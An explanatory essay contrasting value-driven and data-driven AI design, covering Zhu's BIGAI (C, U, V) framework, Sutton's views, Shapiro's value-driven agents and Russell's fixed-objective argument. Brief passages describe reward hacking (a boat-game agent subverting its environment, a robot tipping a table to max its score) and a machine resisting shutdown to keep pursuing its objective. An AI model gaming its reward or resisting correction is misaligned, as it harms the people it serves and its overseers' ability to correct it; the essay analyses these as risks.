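# Value-Driven and Data-Driven Design of AI, and How Machines Infer Human Values

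## What do value-driven and data-driven mean?

Value-driven design and data-driven design are two approaches to building artificial intelligence. In value-driven design, engineers give a system an explicit set of values, which it uses to choose its goals and actions. In data-driven design, engineers fit a general model to large amounts of data, and the system learns its behaviour from the data. The most familiar products of this approach are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for the data-driven approach in *Learning from the ground up*, a note for the new year of 2022. He wrote that after decades of attention to algorithms, the field was at last ready to accept the central role of data and of models large enough to exploit it. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who set up the Beijing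 Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, has stated the value-driven view most explicitly.

Consider a household robot that has to clear a kitchen table after dinner. On the table are plates, half-full glasses and an open laptop.

A data-driven team would collect thousands of recordings of tables being cleared, many of them made by people steering a robot's arms by remote control. It would then train a neural network to turn camera images and an instruction ("clear the table") into arm movements. In the recordings, people lift laptops aside with dry hands, so the robot will probably do the same. The network contains no explicit rule that laptops matter. If the robot drags a wet cloth across a keyboard, the team would usually try to fix the problem by collecting more data.

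A value-driven team would start from a list of concerns: tidiness, the safety of property, and the comfort of the people in the house. Each is a value dimension, and the program scores the scene on all of them. After dinner the tidiness score is low, so the system generates the goal of an empty table, perhaps before anyone asks. It then compares ways to clear the table. Wiping with a wet cloth beside the laptop would raise the score for tidiness but lower the score for the safety of property, so the robot moves the laptop first. If the robot gets this wrong, the engineers check the scores and their weights.

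The two approaches overlap, because the second robot still has to recognise a laptop in a camera image, usually with a neural network fitted to data.

### The basic terms

A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over time. Designers write reward functions to state what they value, but can fail to capture it. For example, a careless reward function for the kitchen might give one point for every object that leaves the table, so throwing the laptop into the sink would also earn a point. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a failure of this kind in a boat game, where a misspecified reward encouraged the learning agent to subvert its environment.

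"Value function" has two senses, and both appear in this literature. In reinforcement learning it means the total future reward expected from a state, given a policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, E the average over possible outcomes, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns 10 points only when the last plate enters the dishwasher, and γ is 0.9. A state certain to lead to that moment in two steps has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. In BIGAI's papers, a value function instead measures how well the agent is meeting one of its needs, so a messy table might score 0.2 on tidiness. This is closer to what other researchers call a reward, because it rates only the present state.

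Human values are what people care about, such as safety, honesty or comfort. They are easily confused with preferences, which rank options. A 2017 post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, *the value alignment problems problem*, complained that AI researchers who speak of values usually mean what an economist would call the user's preferences. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) explained why the difference matters. In one psychological test, a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, then receives the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. A model that treats choices as preferences would infer that these children prefer fewer treats. Even for adults, the target is unclear. *Value Alignment*, a Stanford lecture (Hu, 2026), distinguishes four candidates: what people intend, what they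 prefer, what would be in their best interest and what is morally right.

In pretraining, the first step in making a chatbot, engineers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the chatbot's answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

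### Three questions under one pair of labels

People who set "value-driven" against "data-driven" tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether the system has motives of its own or waits for instructions. A motive here is a quantity that the system keeps trying to raise without being asked, and it need not involve feelings. *Combining Self-Motivation with Planning and Inference in a Self-Motivated Cognitive Agent Framework* (Liu, 2012) distinguishes planning agents, which fulfil a user's goals, from self-motivated agents, which optimise a utility of their own, and tries to combine the two. A robot that tidies the plates because its tidiness score has dropped is self-motivated. Researchers who favour data-driven methods can also want self-motivated AI. Efros, for example, endorses a definition he heard as a teenager in the Soviet Union, that AI is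 when a computer "will want to write poetry", and he expects to get closer to it through systems that learn to predict raw sensory input.

Another question is whether designers write the values or the system learns them. A designer can set a penalty of 50 points for wetting electronics, or the system can estimate the penalty from people's ratings, corrections or choices. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Such learning predates today's chatbots. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2002) put a software agent into the online community LambdaMOO, where 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months. The agent learned nontrivial preferences for a number of users. The two approaches can also be combined. At about the same time, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed instilling values through both explicit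 programming and experiential teaching.

The last question is whether people can find the values in a separate part of the system, read them and edit them. In the kitchen robot, for example, can an engineer locate the penalty for wetting electronics and change it? A separate part is not always readable. A reward model is a separate network, but nobody can read a rule about laptops from it, because what it has learned is spread over a vast number of weights. The same would be true of a more recent proposal, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, to let a neural network define an agent's reward from its interactions with the user and the environment. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) says that how people can identify values within a system still needs more research.

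Four kinds of system show how the answers combine.

| System | Motives of its own? | Values written or learned? | Separate and readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No, it responds to a prompt | Mostly learned | No |
| Game-playing reinforcement learner | Yes, inside the game | Written reward, learned play | The reward is; the learned play is not |
| Rule-based planner | No, it waits for a goal | Written | Yes, where preferences have their own rules |
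| BIGAI's agent | Yes | Both | Separate, readable in part |

The game player is both value-driven and data-driven. It learns from an enormous number of games, and one written rule guides all of that learning by scoring a win as plus one and a loss as minus one. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that if a programmer swaps the two signs and retrains the system, it becomes very good at losing. So the value is explicit and takes seconds to edit, but the edit has no effect until the system is retrained.

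The planner fits neither label well, because it needs no training data and has no concerns of its own. It has a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and its effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal someone has typed in. If the goal is an empty table, it will treat a laptop like a plate unless a rule distinguishes them.

BIGAI's agent, the most prominent value-driven design, is the hardest to place because it has learned components throughout, including in its value system. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by its cognitive architecture C, its skills U and its value functions V. V is designed as a separate component with dimensions such as health, wealth and reputation, and a "value selector" picks which of them to pursue at each moment. But the skills can be neural networks fitted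 to data, and the agent can acquire new value dimensions by watching more experienced agents. Its priorities, such as health over wealth, come from parameters that the paper describes as a latent embedding, meaning a string of numbers with no labels, so an engineer could read the names of the agent's values but not how it ranks them.

### Where the terms come from

The phrase predates BIGAI by almost twenty years. Daniel Shapiro titled his 2001 Stanford doctoral thesis *Value-driven agents*. *Separating Skills from Preference* (Shapiro and Langley, 2002) presented the central idea to the machine-learning community. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) calls it the separation hypothesis, which holds that a good way to build an agent is to encode what it may do separately from what it prefers among those options.

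Their test case was a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. The researchers wrote a single driving skill for that car in Icarus, their language for programming agents, and trained it under four different reward functions. The "airport driver" lost reward for straying from its target speed. The "safe driver" lost reward when it came close to a collision. The "goldfish driver", named for the imaginary fishbowl it carried, lost reward for any manoeuvre. The "reckless driver" gained reward from near misses. The same skill produced four distinct driving styles. The safe driver kept the longest following distance and strayed furthest from its target speed, which was not part of its reward function. Values influenced behaviour only where the written skill left a choice open. The reckless driver, for example, sought out danger but could not ram the car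 ahead, because the skill forced an emergency brake first.

In a second experiment, an agent with the structured driving plan learned about a hundred times faster than one that could consider every action in every situation. Shapiro and Gervasio take this as support for separation. It seems to be better evidence for hand-written plans, because both agents had the same reward function, but the structured agent had 24 state-action pairs to learn about and the other had more than 20,000. Although people wrote the rewards, even these first value-driven agents learned from experience what each manoeuvre was worth.

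The same project produced an early use of the phrase "value alignment", now common in AI safety. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the economist's principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another with different aims. They added the complication that a person and a machine perceive the world differently. The kitchen robot may be unable to sense water seeping under the laptop, so it can do damage that doesn't affect its reward. To fix this, designers first give the agent stand-in features, such as the distance between the cloth and the laptop, until it can affect the person's welfare only through things its reward also covers. They then set the reward for each situation x that the agent perceives equal to the person's expected utility in the corresponding real situation y, or R(x) = E[U(y) | x]. An agent aligned in this way always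 chooses the action the person would prefer, and Shapiro and Shachter proved that designers can always achieve this alignment.

Shapiro and Gervasio concede that without good stand-in features, a person may have to assess a very large number of situations. The method also assumes that the person has a stable utility function to measure, but Sotala cites experimental evidence that people do not have one.

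Other papers use "value-driven" differently. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes a version of Icarus that calculates its reward internally and drops skills with low expected returns, which brings it closer to having motives. *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) applies the term to a machine that acts on ethical principles drawn from cases.

Zhu came to the subject from the statistical side and had helped bring large annotated image collections into computer vision. In 2017 he published a long essay in Chinese, later translated into English as *AI: The Era of Big Integration*. The essay centres on a comparison of two birds. A parrot repeats words it hears often enough, without knowing what they refer to. Zhu likens the chatbots and image classifiers of the time to the parrot. He calls their method "big data for small tasks" because they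 use up to billions of examples to learn one narrow skill, such as recognising faces.

The crow is a wild carrion crow in a Japanese city that finds a nut it cannot crack, even by dropping it from a height. It places the nut on a road, where cars crush the shell, but fetching the kernel from traffic could kill it. So it watches an intersection, connects the lights with the cars stopping, drops its next nut on a crosswalk and walks out to eat when the cars halt. Nobody trained it, it had few examples to learn from, and its brain runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. Zhu concludes that a machine of this kind needs a body that interacts with the world and an internal model that includes a value function. He calls the programme "small data for big tasks" and still used the slogan in a 2023 keynote. By 2025 he was using the parrot to represent large language models. In *AI gets a mind of its own* (2025),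 a feature in *Science* that BIGAI and Peking University supported, he says that general AI differs from current language models as a crow differs from a parrot.

Zhu calls the crow a metaphor and grants that parrot-style systems have commercial uses. He also raises the objection that human intelligence may itself be a product of big data, since millions of years of evolution designed and trained it. The same objection could apply to the crow. Zhu doesn't fully answer it. He observes that tasks always seem to drive what people perceive and do, but admits that psychologists and cognitive scientists have not made clear how many tasks there are.

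Zhu doesn't raise a further difficulty with the crow example. The crow has its own motive for going after the nut, which is hunger. But no designer wrote that hunger, and nobody can open the crow and edit it. By Zhu's own account, it works through brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. The crow is therefore a good argument for machines that pursue their own goals and learn from few examples, but it doesn't support the idea that a machine's values should sit in a part that people can read.

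## What are the arguments for and against building AI around explicit values?

Song-Chun Zhu argued for value-driven AI in an hour-long speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In the published text, *Song-Chun Zhu's 20,000-Character Speech* (2026), he describes intelligence as active exploration that comes from an inner value system, and contrasts it with passively fitting outside data. In an interview with Tencent Tech during the conference, he said that scaling up language models with more data and computing power would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability.

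Zhu and his colleagues give several separate arguments for explicit values, and some are much better than others.

### Tasks and motives

A person who walks into a messy kitchen can often tell what needs doing. In *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with a Chinese financial news outlet, Zhu counts "seeing what needs to be done" among the marks of general intelligence. From this he can argue that a general intelligence needs values of its own, because it must find its own tasks and can only choose among them if it values some outcomes over others. On this argument, a language model isn't a general intelligence, because it only responds to prompts and has no such values. According to Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026* (2026), Zhu said in Shanghai that today's large models have no inner motive and can never answer the question "why should I do this?"

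Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a critic of hand-built AI, accepts much of this. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. Patel replied that a language model has a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton disagreed, saying that predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Patel then argued that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal.

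The argument for built-in motives is weaker if people can supply the goal. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton* observes that even if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the goals need not be the agent's own, as with an intelligent servant. The owner of the kitchen robot could tell it once to keep the room in order, and it could then deal with the plates, the spilled milk and the empty soap dispenser without further requests, provided it could judge what the instruction covered. Zhu might answer that the instruction has become the robot's motive, but if one sentence in a prompt can supply a motive, this doesn't show that the robot needs a special value component.

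The dispute is partly about a definition. Zhu told Tencent Tech that AGI has three basic features: it can handle unlimited tasks, it generates its own tasks, and it acts from values, so that it knows what it should and shouldn't do. By that definition, a system without values is not AGI. The more interesting claim is that such a system could never handle unlimited tasks or generate its own.

Researchers can give a machine motives without writing a list of human needs. Efros counts curiosity among the data-driven methods he favours. A curious agent might get a reward for visiting places where its predictions fail, which gives it a motive to explore without any reference to hunger, safety or reputation.

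### Conflicting values in the training text

He and colleagues close their paper on the (C, U, V) framework by arguing that chatbot designers should define clear values in advance. Training text comes from a huge range of people, whose values often conflict. A model that learns to imitate all of them can give answers with mistaken or contradictory values, some far from mainstream social norms. He and colleagues use ChatGPT as their example, but give no measurements of how often it contradicts itself.

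Of the two complaints here, inconsistency and error, predefined values mainly address inconsistency. If the penalty for risking the laptop is 50 points, it stays at 50 however someone words the request, but that number may still be wrong.

Designers who predefine values also pick a side in a conflict without resolving it. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe might share a house with the kitchen robot. Ana ranks tidiness above quiet, and quiet above the safety of property. Ben ranks quiet above safety, and safety above tidiness. Chloe ranks safety above tidiness, and tidiness above quiet. Two of the three put tidiness above quiet, two put quiet above safety, and two put safety above tidiness, so the majority preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whatever order the designers give the robot, it will go against the preference of two of the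 three housemates on at least one pair of concerns.

A model trained on text from all three housemates also favours somebody, and it may favour different people on different days. The advantage of a written order is that Ana, Ben and Chloe can see who lost out and complain about it.

It is also unclear how much He and colleagues would predefine. Their framework lets each agent's priorities depend on its upbringing, social contacts and culture. They present this as a strength because the same set of dimensions can represent both individualist and collectivist cultures. But if the priorities are left open, the dimensions alone don't settle the conflicts they complain about in chatbots.

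Conflicting human values can also re-enter He and colleagues' agent through its data. The experienced agents from whom it learns new values may disagree with one another, as parents do. Human values can also affect how it perceives a scene, because it builds a graph of the objects and their relations using networks that developers train on large labelled datasets. The researchers want these graphs to cover the "reasonable" things people do in a kitchen, which for them excludes dismantling it. The labels will therefore reflect someone's decisions about what is reasonable.

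Sutton asked Patel in their interview whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but pointed out that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to take part in harm, without settling what true morality is. This is probably the best argument for predefining values. Designers would write down a few that nearly everyone shares and leave the contested ones open.

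### Inspection and control

At a SafeAI conference panel in 2023, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI risk, asked Zhu how people could keep AGI agents in check. According to a *Science* feature that BIGAI supported, Zhu replied that developers can gradually loosen the limits on an agent's capabilities and its "value space", the range of values it can act on, as the agent proves safe and controllable. He compared this to robots, which start out in a cage and slowly get more permissions, and to self-driving cars, which now operate on particular roads. He added that people will be better equipped to control AGI agents if they can explicitly represent the agents' cognitive architecture and understand how it works.

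One argument for explicit values, from Zhu's reply, is that they make a system easier to control. People who can read a system's values can spot a dangerous one before the system acts on it. If the values sit in a separate component, people can also restrict them. Neither is easy when a network's values are spread across billions of weights.

The cage barely supports this argument, because a cage works on any robot, whatever its design. A company can similarly restrict a chatbot by letting it draft emails for a month before letting it send them. Restricting the value space, however, does require a value component. Developers might, for example, give a new agent values concerning tidiness and its battery but not yet its reputation.

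In the (C, U, V) framework, the value space is meant to grow. He et al. describe agents that begin with personal needs such as safety and comfort, then acquire values that concern other people, and finally society. Developers who wanted to release values one at a time would have to halt this growth or approve each new dimension as it appeared.

Explicit values can also be hard to interpret. He et al. define the value outcome of a scene as an "unknown underlying function" of the scene's graph, which the agent learns by acting and observing the results. An engineer can find the word "health" in the system without knowing which scenes the agent will treat as healthy. Goals can also exist outside the value component. Sutton warns in his interview that an AI that absorbs knowledge from another AI could also absorb hidden goals. Similarly, a skill trained on recordings of hurried waiters could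 make the kitchen robot favour speed over care, and an inspector who looked only at the value component would miss this preference.

Still, labels help an engineer decide what to test first. If "reputation" is on the list, the engineer knows to test what the agent does after an embarrassing mistake, which would be harder to think of with an unlabelled network. How much this helps depends on whether the labels predict behaviour, and especially on whether editing one value changes what the agent does in the expected way.

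The *Science* feature proposes, as a further safeguard, that an AGI's architecture might include a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others think and want, along with the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. That rule works best between beings with similar needs. For example, a robot that doesn't mind being switched off every night could wrongly assume that its owner wouldn't mind either.

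### Learning from little data

Zhu's argument for "small data, big tasks" is that an agent can use its motives to identify which parts of the world matter. It can then ignore the rest and seek out the experience it lacks, so it should need fewer examples than a system that has to model everything. In the interview with Yuan, Zhu recommends this as China's research direction. He also lists the massive data that China's large population provides for training models as a national advantage, so he isn't proposing to do without big data.

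Reinforcement learning shows how a goal can speed up learning. Sutton explains this with temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. A chess program gets its only reward at the end of the game, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. So the program learns a value function V in the reinforcement-learning sense, a running prediction of the final result. After every move it calculates

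δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the position before the move, s′ the position after it, r any immediate reward and γ the discount on later rewards. Suppose the program rates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a rook and now rates it at 0.7. With r at 0 and γ at 1, δ is 0.2. The program can use this positive number to reinforce the capture at once, without waiting for checkmate. In Sutton's example from human life, an entrepreneur may wait ten years for a payoff, but each sign of progress rewards the steps that led to it.

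This reward signal is only one number per step. Patel asked whether it could carry all the unspoken knowledge that a new employee picks up at work. Sutton answered that an agent learns from everything it senses, not just from the reward. Most of what it learns is a model of what its actions will lead to, and the reward is a "small, crucial part" of that model. On this account, a motive determines what is worth learning, but the agent still needs a lot of experience to learn it.

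Game-playing programs are a difficult case for Zhu's claim, because they have a perfectly clear goal and still need enormous numbers of games to learn. Their skill at one game also doesn't transfer well to others. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a Google DeepMind system, could learn many games but had to train separately for each one. Sutton replied that its makers never tried to build one agent for all the games, but he added that no current method generalises well from one situation to another. If he is right, adding motives won't by itself give a machine the crow's ability to learn from a few tries.

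BIGAI's own design also needs large amounts of data. He and colleagues say that training on large labelled datasets will allow their scene-reading networks to cope with unfamiliar scenes. The "small data" in the slogan can therefore only mean the data the agent needs after that training.

Motives can also stop learning early. He and colleagues discuss monkeys that master feeding, survival and reproduction, see no value in learning more, and stop improving. Monkeys can strike stones or pieces of wood together, which could eventually make fire, but they don't see why fire would be worth having. An agent might get stuck in the same way if its designers gave it too short a list of needs.

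### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for learning is in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. It describes a pattern that repeats in one field after another. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually a breakthrough comes instead from general methods of search and learning, which get better as computers get cheaper.

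Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded again in Go some twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, Zhu's field, neural networks with very little built-in structure replaced methods that looked for edges and cylinders in images.

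Sutton's essay concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that designers should build in only the methods that can discover them. The essay isn't about values, but its argument is easy to extend to them. A plan in which values progress from personal needs through relationships to society is a simple theory of what minds contain. If such theories are always eventually outperformed by methods that discover those contents themselves, this one will be too.

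A defender of explicit values can fairly reply that in every game Sutton mentions, people wrote down the objective and nobody replaced it. Programmers told the chess program that checkmate wins, so it didn't have to learn that from data. The hand-written advice about how to win lost out. The history therefore counts heavily against hand-built skills and reasoning (which correspond to U and C in BIGAI's framework), but much less against written values. It does count somewhat against BIGAI's ladder of needs, because the ladder is a psychological theory as well as a goal.

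Zhu, by contrast, told Tencent Tech that an animal's cognitive architecture limits what it can learn, however much data and training it gets. He compared scaling up a language model to giving a student a pile of exam papers in advance. The student may do well in the exam without gaining any general ability. But nobody designed animals' architectures by hand. Evolution found them through a very long search, which is closer to Sutton's approach than to Zhu's.

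Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one seventy-year period and may not apply to the next seventy years.

### Sutton against imitation

Patel notes that people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify devoting vast amounts of computing power to language models. Sutton thinks these models are the wrong place to start, because they learn what a person would say and not what will happen in the world. When a model answers a question in ordinary use, its set-up provides no way to check whether the answer was right, so it has nothing to learn from. He grants that language models exploit computing power on a huge scale, but they also build in large amounts of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them. He points to DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which improved on the earlier AlphaGo by learning without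 human knowledge.

Sutton instead wants an agent that keeps learning from rewards throughout its life. It has a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out what situation it is in, and a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. This is a small cognitive architecture, so Sutton clearly accepts some built-in structure, but he objects to building in the content.

Sutton therefore agrees with Zhu about motives but disagrees about design. The two also differ over imitation. In BIGAI's framework, an agent can pick up values by copying others, while Sutton denies that imitation is a basic form of animal learning. He says infants wave their hands about and see what happens. Patel countered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt and prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy its elders.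 Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. The addition may be large for values, because if people learn much of what they think about honesty or fairness from those around them, an agent that ignored human example would miss much of this.

After the interview, Patel described imitation on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts a single token. Human text can then give a model a starting point from which trial and error sometimes succeeds. He compared text to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation into a dead end. If language models do reach AGI first, as he expects, he thinks the systems they build next will probably follow Sutton's vision, so on his view the disagreement is mostly about where to begin.

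None of this specifies what the reward should be. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary and might be winning for a chess program or getting nuts for a squirrel. That is adequate for a theory of intelligence, but people who have to live with the agent will care a great deal about which reward it pursues. The choice matters even more for the agents that Silver and Sutton (2025) forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience.

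Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. A high-level objective represents what people want, and a reward function below it selects and combines signals measured in the world. For someone who wants to sleep better, those signals might include hours of sleep and the noise in the bedroom. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should count as rewards, which signal takes priority when two conflict, or what stops the agent from exploiting the reward while drifting away from what the user meant. These are good questions, and anyone who writes an explicit value system has to answer them too.

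Ordinary engineering may provide some of the answers. In the discussion below *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, one commenter expects developers to train models out of flagrant lying the same way they train them to get sums right, because feedback on both is easy to obtain. But the commenter cautions that Silver and Sutton have future systems in mind, in which reinforcement learning plays a much more powerful role.

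### Writing values down

Another argument for learning is that no list of human values could be complete. What people care about depends on more details of their situation than designers could write down, and any concern they leave out has no effect when the system compares plans. So the system should learn what people care about from people themselves.

Sutton makes a version of this argument when he talks about learning on the job. He says the world is so big that nobody can teach an agent everything beforehand. The agent has to find out what the particular people it works with like, which may differ from what people like on average.

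The number of weights needed grows quickly when concerns affect one another. Suppose a household has 20 concerns. If each one adds to the total separately, 20 weights are enough. But noise, for example, matters more when the baby is asleep and less when the smoke alarm has just gone off. If each of the 20 concerns can be present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is too many for anyone to write a number for each.

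A learned system has to deal with the same million combinations, though, and its data will cover only a few of them. It has to generalise to the rest, which Sutton himself says current methods do badly. A written value also doesn't have to spell out every case. Designers can write "the comfort of the people in the house" and let the robot learn what makes these people comfortable.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this division of labour in simulation. Its method takes a list of named values and learns a separate reward function for each from comparisons between courses of behaviour. The researchers knew the true rewards in their two test environments, so they could check the learned rewards directly. The learned rewards came reasonably close in both, though learning was harder in the environment where rewards followed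 context-dependent rules, which are also hard to capture in hand-written lists. The result doesn't show that the method would work on real people, whose true rewards nobody knows, but it does show that values can be both explicit and learned. The impossibility of a complete list is therefore no reason to give up on naming values.

### The danger of a fixed objective

Russell's question to Zhu about control fits a longer argument that Russell made in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Designers give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it as well as it can. People can't state exactly what they want, so the objective will be slightly wrong. This error becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable, because it gets better at finding outcomes that score well on the written objective but badly on what people actually want. The machine also has a reason to resist correction,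 because it can't achieve its objective if someone switches it off.

A lot depends on what "slightly" means. Suppose the written reward differs from the true one by at most ε in every situation. The machine can then overrate its own plan by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is again the discount on later rewards, and underrate the best plan by at most the same amount. Following the written reward perfectly therefore costs no more than

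2ε/(1 − γ)

in true reward. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that comes to 0.2. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 10, so the loss is minor.

A reward that is right in nearly every case can still be dangerous if it is badly wrong in a few. Suppose there are a thousand ways to clear the kitchen table, and the written reward scores 999 of them exactly as the family would. The remaining way is to tip the table over, which gets the highest score of all because it empties the table in two seconds and keeps the wet cloth away from the laptop. A robot that can compare all thousand methods will tip the table every night, while one that picks a method at random will do so about once in a thousand dinners.

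In Shanghai, Zhu said that talk of human extinction is to a considerable extent a marketing strategy for AI start-ups, though he added that safety and regulation matter. Russell's argument doesn't depend on whether start-ups profit from repeating it.

A better reply is that the argument is about fixed objectives, not explicit ones. A reward model learned from people's ratings can have the same kinds of gaps, and a strong optimiser will find them too. With a written reward, someone might at least notice that it contains no penalty for breakages. Russell's remedy is a machine that remains unsure what people want and keeps learning it from them, an idea he and his colleagues have developed as "assistance games".

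Zhu can also say that the values in his framework aren't fixed. He and colleagues want their agent to differ from an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unchanging task reward, which they describe as disregarding everything else in its environment. But values can also change for the worse. In one of their examples, an agent that keeps getting higher rewards when it prioritises health gives health more weight in future. By the same rule, a household robot that finds tidiness easy to improve and people's comfort difficult would give tidiness more and more weight. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, an agent's architecture, skills and values will settle down over time, but they don't prove that the values will settle on something people want.

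Loosening the robot's restrictions gradually would help with the tipped table if the robot began with plastic plates and no laptop, because the family would find the fault before it broke anything valuable. It would fail if the early robot was too weak to lift the table. The fault would then appear only after someone fitted stronger arms, when the robot already had a long record of good behaviour.

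### Claims that experiments can test

No experiment can show whether the definition of AGI should include values, or whether Ana's priorities should prevail over Ben's. Several other claims in the dispute are empirical, and researchers can say in advance what evidence would count against them.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent needs its own values to find useful tasks | Put two agents with the same skills in unfamiliar homes, one with a value component and one with a single standing instruction | Both find equally useful tasks |
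| Predefined values make behaviour more consistent | Put the same dilemmas to both kinds of system in many different wordings | Both change their answers equally often |
| People can control a system by editing its explicit values | Change one weight, having written down what should happen and what should stay the same | Behaviour doesn't follow the prediction, or changes elsewhere |
| Motives reduce the need for data | Remove the value component, keep everything else, and count the examples each version needs | Both need about the same number |
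| Hand-built value structures lose to learned ones as computing power grows | Compare the two at several levels of computing power | The hand-built structure keeps its lead |
| Strong optimisation exposes small gaps in a reward | Let the system search harder and harder while people judge the outcomes | People's judgments keep improving along with the score |

Sutton expects built-in knowledge to win at first, so if a system with hand-built structures beat one with learned structures at a single level of computing power, the result would fit both his view and Zhu's. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to measure how the gap between the systems changes as computing power increases.

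## How would an AI driven by its own value system work?

The most detailed plan for an AI with its own value system is the (C, U, V) framework of He and colleagues. The agent has a cognitive architecture (C), a set of skills (U) and a set of values (V). C is a chain of modules that select the values that matter at the moment and the skills that could serve them, describe the current scene and a possible better one, and act to bring the better one about. The agent then adjusts the modules based on the result and repeats the process.

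### A hungry agent in a kitchen

He and colleagues explain most of the framework through one example, a hungry agent in a kitchen. Its cycle begins with the value selector:

Vselect(V; θagent)

The input before the semicolon is V, the full set of the agent's values. The adjustable numbers after the semicolon are a profile of the agent that combines innate preferences with norms it has learned from its culture. The output shows which value dimensions are on and which are off. The hungry agent switches on sustenance, but an extremely diligent agent might choose responsibility over comfort and finish its work before eating.

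The formula seems to lack an input. In the text, the selector responds to the scene and to the agent's current state, but neither appears in the brackets. If V is only a list of value functions, the selector can't detect that the agent is hungry. It can if V also includes current scores, such as 0.2 for sustenance and 0.8 for comfort.

The skill selector comes next:

Uselect(U, Vselect, x; θUselect)

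The agent chooses which of all its skills to use, based on the selected values and the scene x. A hungry agent might use visual recognition to find food, language to read a recipe or ask someone a question, and movement to open the refrigerator and cook.

With those skills the agent builds a parse graph, a description of the scene as objects joined by relations:

PGGen(x, Uselect; θPG)

The objects might include a stove, a pot and some vegetables, and the relations might be "the pot is on the stove" and "the stove heats the pot". A less skilled agent might record the stove and the pot but miss that the stove heats the pot. The agent must also update the graph as things change. When it slices a carrot, for example, it must add the slices as new objects.

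Another module then imagines a graph of the kitchen as it could be:

PGPlanGen(x, Uselect, Vselect; θPGplan)

This future graph shows a scene that the agent expects to raise the selected values, such as a hot meal on the table. There may be several such scenes. The agent could cook from scratch or microwave a ready meal, and it may have to choose between a quick, unhealthy snack and a nutritious meal that takes longer. To get from the present graph to the future one, the agent searches for a sequence of actions that is likely to work without using too many resources, and it plans again if an ingredient turns out to be missing.

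To carry out the plan, the agent learns a policy that maximizes the expected total reward for the task. It earns more for chopping vegetables evenly than raggedly, and it earns nothing for boiling water until it cooks with the water, so it has to connect a late reward with an early action.

Value feedback comes afterwards and measures how much the meal contributed to sustenance and any other selected value. It can differ from the task reward, since perfect cubes of carrot could earn a high task reward while dinner takes three hours and the agent stays hungry. He and colleagues expect a policy that maximises the task reward to raise the selected values too, but they don't explain how the agent derives the reward from the values. A poorly designed reward can therefore cause problems, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here the agent may have written the reward itself.

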